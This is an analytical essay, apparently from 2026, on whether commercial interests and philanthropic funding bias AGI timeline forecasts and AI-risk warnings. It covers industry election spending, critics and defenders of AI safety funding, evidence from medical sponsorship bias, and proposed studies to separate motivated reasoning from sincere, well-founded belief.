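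OpenAI has commercial incentives both to promote and to dismiss imminent AGI. Investors valued it at $852 billion in 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has the same incentives. It is one of the largest investors in AI companies, and like OpenAI it has lobbied hard against state safety rules, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Anthropic needs investors as much as OpenAI does, but its interest in regulation is more mixed because it campaigns for some rules that it would have to obey.

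A company can act on both incentives at once, because "AGI is near" and "AGI is dangerous" are separate claims. The most profitable belief for OpenAI or a16z is that AGI is coming soon and will be safe. Andreessen comes close to this view, since he expects rapid progress and dismisses the fear. A company could also play down the danger by calling AGI a distant fantasy, but that would put off investors. Commercial pressure therefore probably favours predictions that AGI will arrive early, while it encourages companies both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down.

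### Fear as a sales pitch

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about five kinds of catastrophic risk from AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the timing was no coincidence. A warning that AI is the most consequential technology in history also gives investors a reason to buy, and a company that presents itself as the responsible one gives customers a reason to prefer it.

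The magazine's second example fits the accusation better because it includes a date. On the day Axios published Jack Clark's prediction that AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic hoped to raise tens of billions of dollars more, at a valuation of about $1 trillion.

Two coincidences are weak evidence, since Anthropic warns often and raises money often. If a company announced three funding rounds a year and published six prominent warnings on random days, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one warning fell in the 17 days before a round. A $30 billion round also takes time to arrange, so investors had probably settled most of the terms before Amodei's essay came out. Anthropic could still have timed the essay to suit the round. To find out, someone would have to check several years of its warnings to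 see whether they cluster before rounds.

Investors also had more ordinary reasons to pay higher prices. American AI revenue was about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures had passed $100 billion by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

The New Republic also calls Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, too mild for someone who believes that civilisation may be at risk within a year or two. This was a reasonable objection to the January essay. By the autumn, however, Amodei and other company leaders were suggesting that the industry coordinate to slow down, which is an unusual proposal from companies about to sell shares to investors.

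The suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI said that an early language model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release. It later released the model, and The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says that the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI. The column compares this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to let only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, use its Mythos model. It cites research going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive when they admitted weaknesses in their own case. That could partly explain how a warning helps to sell a product, though a seller who admits ordinary flaws would be unlikely to add that the product could kill large numbers of people.

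The same column includes a commercial forecast with an early date. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who used to lead Microsoft's consumer AI business, said that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months (by August 2027). That date is at least as early as the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work, and Suleyman made his forecast nine months sooner, without philanthropic funding.

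Other critics think companies want protection from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of these cheaper models are Chinese. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would serve national security and also slow some of OpenAI's rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that he thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but hard to separate from commercial worries. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* is much more hostile but also accepts that most of the people it attacks are sincere.

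Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another alleged motive, that executives want a slowdown because they cannot afford to keep spending so much on a race that nobody can win. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they promote imminent AGI to attract investment, because a company that is tired of spending has less need to excite investors. Either motive might be real. But a critic who picks whichever one fits an executive's latest statement can explain anything the executive says or leaves unsaid.

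### Scott Alexander's reply

In his October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander rejects all of these stories about the companies. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He relies mainly on the AI Impacts survey for the first argument. Most of its respondents were academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. The first figure ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question, so "over half" describes only the top of the range. Even 38% is a large share of a group that mostly had no AI company to promote. The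 survey does not show that academics are as worried as company staff, because that would require asking both groups the same question.

The same survey supports the accusers on timing, because its median forecast of 2047 is about twenty years later than the dates company leaders now give. Alexander's best evidence that concern about danger is widespread therefore comes from researchers who mostly did not expect AGI soon.

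Researchers with no company affiliation can still depend on company money. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, they found that more than half of the AI ethics faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. In 2023 Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues found that industry's presence among authors of language technology research had grown by 180% between 2017 and 2022. It is hard to say which way this money would push a professor's views. A company might welcome the view that AI is powerful, or that it is harmless, but it has little reason to fund the view that its products could end humanity. Corporate funding therefore does little to weaken Alexander's claim about danger. It would matter more for a professor's AGI timeline, since a sponsor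 can benefit from a prediction that AGI will arrive soon.

Alexander also compares individual researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Bengio began campaigning about the dangers of AI in 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, though he would be the one with a reason to spread fear if it were good marketing. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google.

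Some people also gave up money to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is strong evidence that he was not trying to raise OpenAI's value. But he then started the AI Futures Project, which depends on donors. Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, left OpenAI to found a nonprofit. Their departures are evidence against the suspicion that they wanted to raise the value of company shares, but not against the suspicion that they wanted grants. However, both held their views before they needed grants.

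Alexander's second argument is about the history of the warnings. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated with Yudkowsky and others how to handle superintelligence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before starting OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked governments to regulate it.

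These statements show that the three men did not invent the fear to promote companies that did not yet exist. An account of OpenAI in 2017 is more useful because it describes what people said in private. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as the company's ethics and policy adviser, and Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. According to Hedley, Brockman kept asking how the idea would help OpenAI raise money and win. Hedley's proposal had no audience outside the company, so it was not a sales pitch. His account also shows that concern about an arms race and the desire for commercial success existed in the same firm.

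The same history also gives critics some support. Altman's 2015 proposal was for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he presumably counted the company he was about to found among the good guys. Amodei's debate with Yudkowsky places him early on in the community that AI safety donors support, which roughly matches what Gebru and Torres say about the people who went on to build AI. The early remarks show that Amodei, Altman and Musk have long believed that AI is dangerous, but none included a predicted date for AGI, so they cannot show whether the three men's timelines became shorter once they had investors.

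The third argument, that the plots would backfire, has more support now than it would have had in 2023. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. If the companies had frightened people in order to sell to them, they would have badly damaged their own standing with the public. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is publishing a book on the industry, makes a related point about Coxon's resignation, which is that AI companies would have a much better image if a publicity campaign could get 100 million views in a day.

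But people sometimes carry out foolish plans. A warning could also alarm voters while exciting investors. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion stock market launch came in the same month as that exit poll.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI companies discourage employees from talking about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried therefore keep resigning in order to speak. When Palisade Research, a safety group, released interviews about such fears, most of the interviewees were former employees. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would presumably let its engineers help. This is good evidence against a company-wide campaign, but weaker evidence about chief executives, who often like to control a message even when they want people to hear it.

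Together, Alexander's arguments make it very unlikely that the companies made up the danger. But Sacks and Weiss-Blatt accuse philanthropists rather than companies, and Taylor's complaint is about early dates, so Alexander's essay could be entirely right without refuting any of them.

### Paying for lighter regulation

The second commercial incentive, to make the dangers seem remote, shows up most clearly in election spending. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. A sister nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. As Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* explains,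 Leading the Future's people and tactics come largely from an earlier campaign by the cryptocurrency industry.

The money comes from very few people. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), citing *The Intercept* and election filings, reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million and that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, a total of at least $50 million from four people. The concern that AI safety depends on too few donors applies at least as strongly to this group.

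The amount the network has raised is harder to establish. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. The rest may be pledges, or money held by the other arms and the nonprofit. A group that wants to intimidate politicians also has a reason to publicize the larger figure.

OpenAI says that it has given the network nothing, that Brockman donated in a personal capacity, and that no outside group speaks for it. *WIRED* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he is not currently involved in its daily decisions. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants". Obsolete, which collected these statements, clearly does not believe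 OpenAI. Even if OpenAI's denial is accurate, congressional aides who mistake the group for the company will treat the two the same way.

Build American AI has paid for messaging that looks spontaneous. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she described the campaign in *WIRED* in May 2026. The campaign makes regulation look risky by presenting China as the greater danger, an argument that does not depend on when AGI will arrive.

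Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog called the Midas Project, later connected Build American AI with two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent imagery and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. If the connection is right, a group on the industry's side helped spread a very short timeline, presumably to make worried people look ridiculous, whereas the accusation attributes such claims to safety funding. Alarming posts online may therefore come from people who aren't alarmed.

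### Anthropic's money on the other side

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules and has three allied super PACs. Newspapers widely described the gift as money to elect sympathetic candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, since politicians thought it had more to spend on campaigns than it did.

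Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group had raised $80 million by the summer or autumn, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic's $40 million is more than Coefficient Giving has awarded the Tarbell Center since 2023. Some of the largest spending on AI warnings therefore comes from a company that sells AI, and neither side's account of the money explains this very well.

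Most of the other donors are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. Six people, including two Anthropic researchers, had given directly to the super PACs under their own names. The largest of these gifts was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. The secrecy is embarrassing because Public First lists accountability and transparency as its main AI policy issue. Transformer's publisher also takes money from AI safety donors, but it still criticised its own side in this case.

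Public First's early advertisements were not about AGI either. They praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting limits on chip exports.

### What the money bought in November

*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, gives spending totals for both networks. The networks spent similar amounts but chose their candidates differently.

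| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's record looks better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a *WIRED* report that most of those in close general-election races lost. The best-known of these was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that American Mission and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her campaign. Democrats did well across the country, so AI may have had little to do with many of these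 results.

The most direct contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

Helping a candidate win does not guarantee the candidate's support on policy, either. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. In Congress, however, opponents of regulation have an advantage that spending totals don't show. It takes less influence to stop a bill than to pass one, because a bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto.

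### Comparing like with like

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results. That is nearly 400 times what Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety that year. The companies' capital spending goes on data centres, chips and power supplies rather than lobbying or journalism, so people who cite such figures to show that the donors are insignificant are comparing different things.

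A firm that has committed $100 billion to AI has a strong reason to keep investors confident, and people may take its data centre construction as a sign that AGI is close. But the firm could also justify a new data centre by demand for the AI services it already sells.

Advocacy spending is the fairer comparison, and there the gap nearly disappears. In the midterms, the network that wanted stricter rules spent slightly more than the one that wanted lighter rules. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in political gifts from the AI industry, but this combines Anthropic's money with that of Andreessen and Brockman, who want the opposite policy. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to politics in all, mainly to Republicans, and Musk spent more than $445 million, but none of them had only AI in mind.

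Election spending figures also exclude most ordinary corporate lobbying and most philanthropic grants to think tanks and journalists, and nobody has added these up on the same basis. The balance could also change quickly. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects AI company employees to put some of their new wealth into safety politics, where only a handful of groups are ready to receive it.

A reader who distrusts the AI Futures Project's dates because of its donors should also distrust Clark's and Suleyman's because of what their companies sell. These commercial incentives also make it harder to believe that philanthropy alone sustains the expectation of early AGI, because company leaders would probably keep giving early dates if all grants stopped, and they have larger audiences than most grantees.

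None of this makes the donor-funded forecasts more reliable. Grants could still have made Kokotajlo's dates too early, even if Clark's are too early because of his shares. The rough agreement between the two men is weak evidence that they are right, because people and data pass constantly between the companies and the nonprofits. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the METR report that moved his team's forecasts in November relied on Anthropic's internal records. If those records overstate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, the company's forecasts and the donor-funded ones will both be wrong for the same reason.

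## What evidence would tell bias from well-founded belief

Kokotajlo's nonprofit depends on grants and Clark owns shares in Anthropic, but neither fact shows that AGI will arrive later than they say. Philosophers use "genetic fallacy" to mean rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists tested the structure and their results supported it.

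In the 1940s C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who assumed his opponents were wrong and explained only why they had made the mistake. Critics who move directly from a list of grants to the word "scam" do the same, and people who defend safety research can do it too. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts doubts about the danger of AI by the type of mistaken thinking it attributes to each, though it also answers the arguments and declines to guess at anyone's hidden motives. It denies that safety research could be a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if the researchers found that safety was easy and lost their jobs. That gives researchers a good reason to welcome such a finding, but it doesn't answer the accusation that they would be slow to believe it.

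### When the source matters

A belief's origins matter to people who can't check the argument for it themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. If only one expert has a reason to distort the truth, the novice should trust the other more. He cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

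A bias that affects a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice would normally ask for a second opinion would share it. Goldman suggests, for example, that researchers might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to improve their chances of funding. Taylor made a similar complaint about AGI timelines eighteen years later.

He also says a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 80% of the time either way, her agreement adds nothing, even though she sometimes dissents. Similar dates from Kokotajlo and Clark are therefore stronger evidence if either would have noticed a mistake by the other.

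Track records may be the best evidence a non-expert can get. In 2001 most people could not have checked a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. AGI forecasts will also become easy to check eventually, but legislators and donors have to act before then. They can judge the forecasters only by their shorter-term predictions, which have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

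### What medicine can measure

Medicine has much better evidence about how a funder's interests affect results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

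The company studies looked at least as good as the others on most standard quality checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence moderate in quality for the effect on results and low for the effect on conclusions, so the ratios are rough.

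Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains why such comparisons are possible. Most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in one area of medicine are often similar enough to combine. The review drew on more than 8,000 of them. There is also no reason to think the other sponsors' money pushes results in one direction.

AGI forecasts have few of these advantages. Forecasters use different definitions, and few publish detailed dates. People who don't depend on safety donors may own AI shares, take research money from technology companies or sell a rival technology, so there is no neutral group to compare with. Drug trials end with measurements of patients, but no one can yet measure the error in an AGI forecast.

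Even in medicine, comparing company-sponsored trials with other trials can mislead, because companies may choose to test their best drugs. Sponsored trials would then look better without any bias in how anyone ran them. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested exactly the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a competitor, Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

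In one study of clinical trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was the sponsor. Most of the difference came from publication bias, because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. If AI forecasting works the same way, a critic should look for forecasts that funded groups made but never published, since the published ones could all be honest and still give a biased picture.

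The problem persists in medicine. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of trials funded by industry and other sources. But these figures reflect sponsors' control over the research as well as their money. As Sismondo points out, drug companies and their contractors usually design the trials, analyse the data and write the articles. A donor who gives a research group general support has much less control, so the effect is probably smaller.

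For AI, the nearest comparison is much weaker. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. Disagreeing with the statement also doesn't show a belief that AGI is near, since someone who expects AGI in 2060 and wants to prepare now would disagree with it. Even a large survey could not show whether safety work had changed people's views or attracted people who already held them.

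### Seven tests

In the table, a well-founded belief is one that a person holds because of good evidence and would give up if the evidence changed. Funders can also select for such beliefs, because they may choose people who have excellent reasons for what they believe.

| Test | Deception | Motivated reasoning | Selection | Well-founded belief | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before the money | Early dates appear in public once they pay | Dates get earlier once they pay | Early dates came first | Early dates came first if the evidence did | Some founders had early dates before large donors arrived |
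| Dates after a loss of funding | Public dates move later | Public and private dates move later | No change | No change | FTX's collapse came just before ChatGPT |
| People who leave | They admit they never believed it | Their dates move later afterwards | Doubters leave more often | Leaving changes nothing | Scattered cases |
| Funded and unfunded forecasters | Funded dates are earlier in public | Funded dates are earlier | Funded dates are earlier | Any gap reflects better evidence | Mixed, with no direct comparison |
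| Accuracy | Too early | Too early | Depends on who gets the money | No consistent error | Errors in both directions |
| Private and public statements | They differ | They match | They match | They match | Little evidence about dates |
| Contrary evidence | Public dates barely move | Bad news for early dates moves them less than good news | People update normally | People update normally | One team has moved both ways |

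Comparing people's private and public statements can expose lying, but it can't distinguish a biased person from a careful one. Checking the accuracy of forecasts is the only test here that could show whether funders select good forecasters or bad ones, but it takes the longest.

Personal finances offer one way to check whether people believe what they say. Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to last. If true, this suggests he is sincere, though the choice also depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is. A 2017 bet is weaker evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. That amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation, which someone who expected no catastrophe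 might also accept.

### What people believed before the money came

Yudkowsky expected AGI soon at a time when almost nobody would pay him to say so. In 1999, aged about 20, he thought that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably kill everyone unless superhuman AI came first. By 2001 his new institute, which then had only a few small backers, hoped to build such an AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010, nor had the AI by 2020.

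His case shows that a person can believe AGI is near without believing it is dangerous. When he predicted an early date, he was hopeful about AGI and trying to speed it up, and he came to fear it later. His case also shows that people can predict AGI much too soon out of enthusiasm or overconfidence, without large grants. After large donors arrived, he mostly refused to name a year, the opposite of what one would expect if they were paying him for early dates.

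In 1998, while a doctoral student, Nick Bostrom published a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the rate at which computers were improving. In a later postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. The forecast period has not yet ended.

Researchers inside the field also criticised early predictions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who worked at Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates closely resembled non-experts'. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that such predictions deserved little trust, even though their institutes wanted people to prepare for AGI.

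The donors' beliefs matter too, because nobody was paying them to hold those beliefs. Tallinn was already rich from Skype when he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and began to support his institute. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long explanation in 2012 of why he would not recommend giving to that institute. By 2016 he had changed his mind about AI and estimated at least a 10% chance of AI that transforms society within twenty years. He had friends in the field by then, so social pressure may have played a part, but the estimate was modest for someone starting a large grant programme.

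These histories make it unlikely that donors' money created the belief that AGI is imminent. They are weaker evidence about whether money sustains it now, because a person can adopt a belief sincerely and later keep it because it is profitable. They also cover only a handful of founders. Someone who joined the field in 2024, when it offered fellowships and salaries, may have come for other reasons.

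One person's forecasts over many years would be better evidence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has predicted AGI in the second half of the 2020s since before the company existed. In 2011 his forecast centred on 2028, and in 2023, long after Google had bought DeepMind, he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Becoming wealthy apparently didn't change his forecast, though neither did twelve years of rapid AI progress.

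### The FTX collapse

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the AI safety field lost one of its largest funders for reasons unrelated to AI. If grants had been keeping people's AGI forecasts early, those who lost their grants should have moved their forecasts later. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, which gave nearly everyone a reason to expect AGI sooner and made any effect of the lost funding hard to isolate.

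In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median date for machines able to do every task moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 in the autumn of 2023. A former FTX grantee whose own date also came thirteen years closer would therefore have changed no more than the typical researcher.

Comparing the changes in the two groups' forecasts could still isolate the effect of the money. Suppose former grantees' forecasts for AGI had moved from 2045 to 2039, while those of similar researchers who never had FTX grants had moved from 2050 to 2037. The grantees' forecasts would have moved six years earlier and the others' thirteen, and the seven-year difference would estimate how much earlier the grants had been making the grantees' forecasts. The two groups would need similar forecasts at the start, since someone who already expects AGI in 2030 cannot move that date thirteen years earlier. No study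 has made this comparison, and it would now be hard to reconstruct what people believed in October 2022.

The loss of funding was also an imperfect test of whether donors influence forecasts. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding in the collapse, so some soon had a new funder. Others had to compete harder for the remaining money, which might have given them more reason to please donors. The Future Fund also put the chance of AGI by 2043 at only 20% when it announced its essay competition in 2022, so a grantee who wanted to agree with it had no reason to predict 2030.

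A future funding shock might be easier to interpret. If AI shares fell because interest rates rose, donors would have less to give even though the technology had not changed. Researchers could then compare how AGI forecasts changed among people who lost grants and people who kept them, provided that someone had recorded both groups' forecasts beforehand.

### What costly exits show

When Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's non-criticism agreement, he thought he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take the shares after journalists reported it, and he kept them.

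His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. If one in 20 people who really believe AI is dangerous would take such a risk, but only one in 1,000 who are pretending would, the refusal multiplies the odds that he was sincere by 50. It does not change the odds of AGI by 2028, because a sincere person would take the same risk whether or not they were right about the date.

The refusal might be evidence about timing if he left because of unreleased research he had seen at OpenAI, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he did. His forecast dates were already early before he joined the company, when he worked for a philanthropically funded nonprofit, so whatever he saw there did not create the belief. He has since returned to donor funding. His income never clearly favoured a later date, so his career is not a good test of whether incentives shaped his forecasts.

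Sincere people can also reason badly. Someone who has risked most of his wealth for a belief may find it painful to discover that he was wrong. There is some evidence against such bias in Kokotajlo's case, since his median AGI forecast moved later during 2025, when progress was slower than in his team's scenario.

Departures that make the news are a biased sample. Newspapers around the world covered Coxon's. A researcher who quits a safety nonprofit because she now expects AGI in 2070 also makes a sacrifice by giving up her salary, but reporters have little reason to write about her. Counting only the departures of alarmed people would make sincere belief look more concentrated on their side than it is.

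### The same tests for sceptics

Sceptics with commercial interests deserve the same treatment. Yann LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end. But he already held this view when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. That he held it against his employer's interests is good evidence that he is sincere.

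His accuracy is more mixed. In an early 2022 interview, he said that no language model would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models were soon answering such questions correctly. Gary Marcus, who writes books and a newsletter for readers tired of AI hype, published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He had made similar criticisms for a decade, so he too held his belief before he had his current audience. Progress since then counts against the title, though he was right that the systems would remain unreliable.

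The tests reveal less about Andreessen, whose opinions align with his investments. The best evidence of his sincerity would be an opinion that conflicted with those investments, such as support for a rule that would cost his firm money. His 2023 essay gives no probability of disaster to compare with later events.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A small experiment could test whether grant-makers prefer people who expect AGI soon. With the applicants' permission, a funder would take 100 old proposals and prepare two versions of each, identical except for one sentence giving the applicant's median date for AGI as 2030 or 2060. Each evaluator would score one version, chosen at random, without knowing which detail differed.

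If reviewers gave grant proposals higher scores when the predicted date for AGI was 2030 than when the same proposals gave a later date, even for projects that would be equally useful at either date, the accusers would have direct evidence that funders prefer early dates. If the scores were about equal, any surplus of early dates among grantees would have to come from who applies and whom the funders approach.

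A larger study would follow everyone who applied to several funders. They would give an independent research team their probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2050, using the same definition of AGI. The funders would not see the answers. Applicants would also predict some results due within a year, such as benchmark scores, so that the team could measure accuracy without waiting for AGI. All applicants, including those who left the field, would answer again each year.

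The most useful comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be similar at the start. Oostrom similarly compared the same drugs under different sponsors. To look for deception, researchers could publish a randomly chosen half of the applicants' answers about AGI timelines under their names and keep the rest confidential, telling applicants before they answer whether their own answers will be public.

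The main results would count as follows:

- **For motivated reasoning:** The winners' dates move earlier than the near-misses' dates, and the winners predict too much progress in the short term. If the winners' short-term predictions become more accurate, they may simply have learned more about AI.
- **For deception:** Named answers give earlier dates than confidential ones.
- **For a harmful selection effect:** Winners already had earlier dates when they applied, their dates then change no more than other people's, and their short-term predictions are worse than those of the applicants who lost.
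- **For the defenders:** Winning a grant does not change people's dates, named and confidential answers agree, and the winners predict at least as well as everyone else.

The study would need about 250 winners and 250 near-misses to reliably detect a two-year effect of funding, if people's forecast dates typically change by about eight years in either direction. BlueDot alone has made 1,276 grants, so a sample of this size is feasible, though a grant of $7,200 may influence someone less than a salary would. The team should also register its methods before collecting data, as some safety researchers already do, to make an unwelcome result harder to bury. Navaie, for example, registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, with a second person checking the coding.

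Both studies would mean little without Coefficient Giving's cooperation. Before deciding whom to fund, it would have to ask everyone its staff seriously considered when they expected AGI. Some would refuse to answer, and sceptics might refuse more often than believers. A safety donor and a critic such as Andreessen could share the cost and agree in advance on what would count as a meaningful difference. The short-term predictions would produce the first results about a year after the study began.
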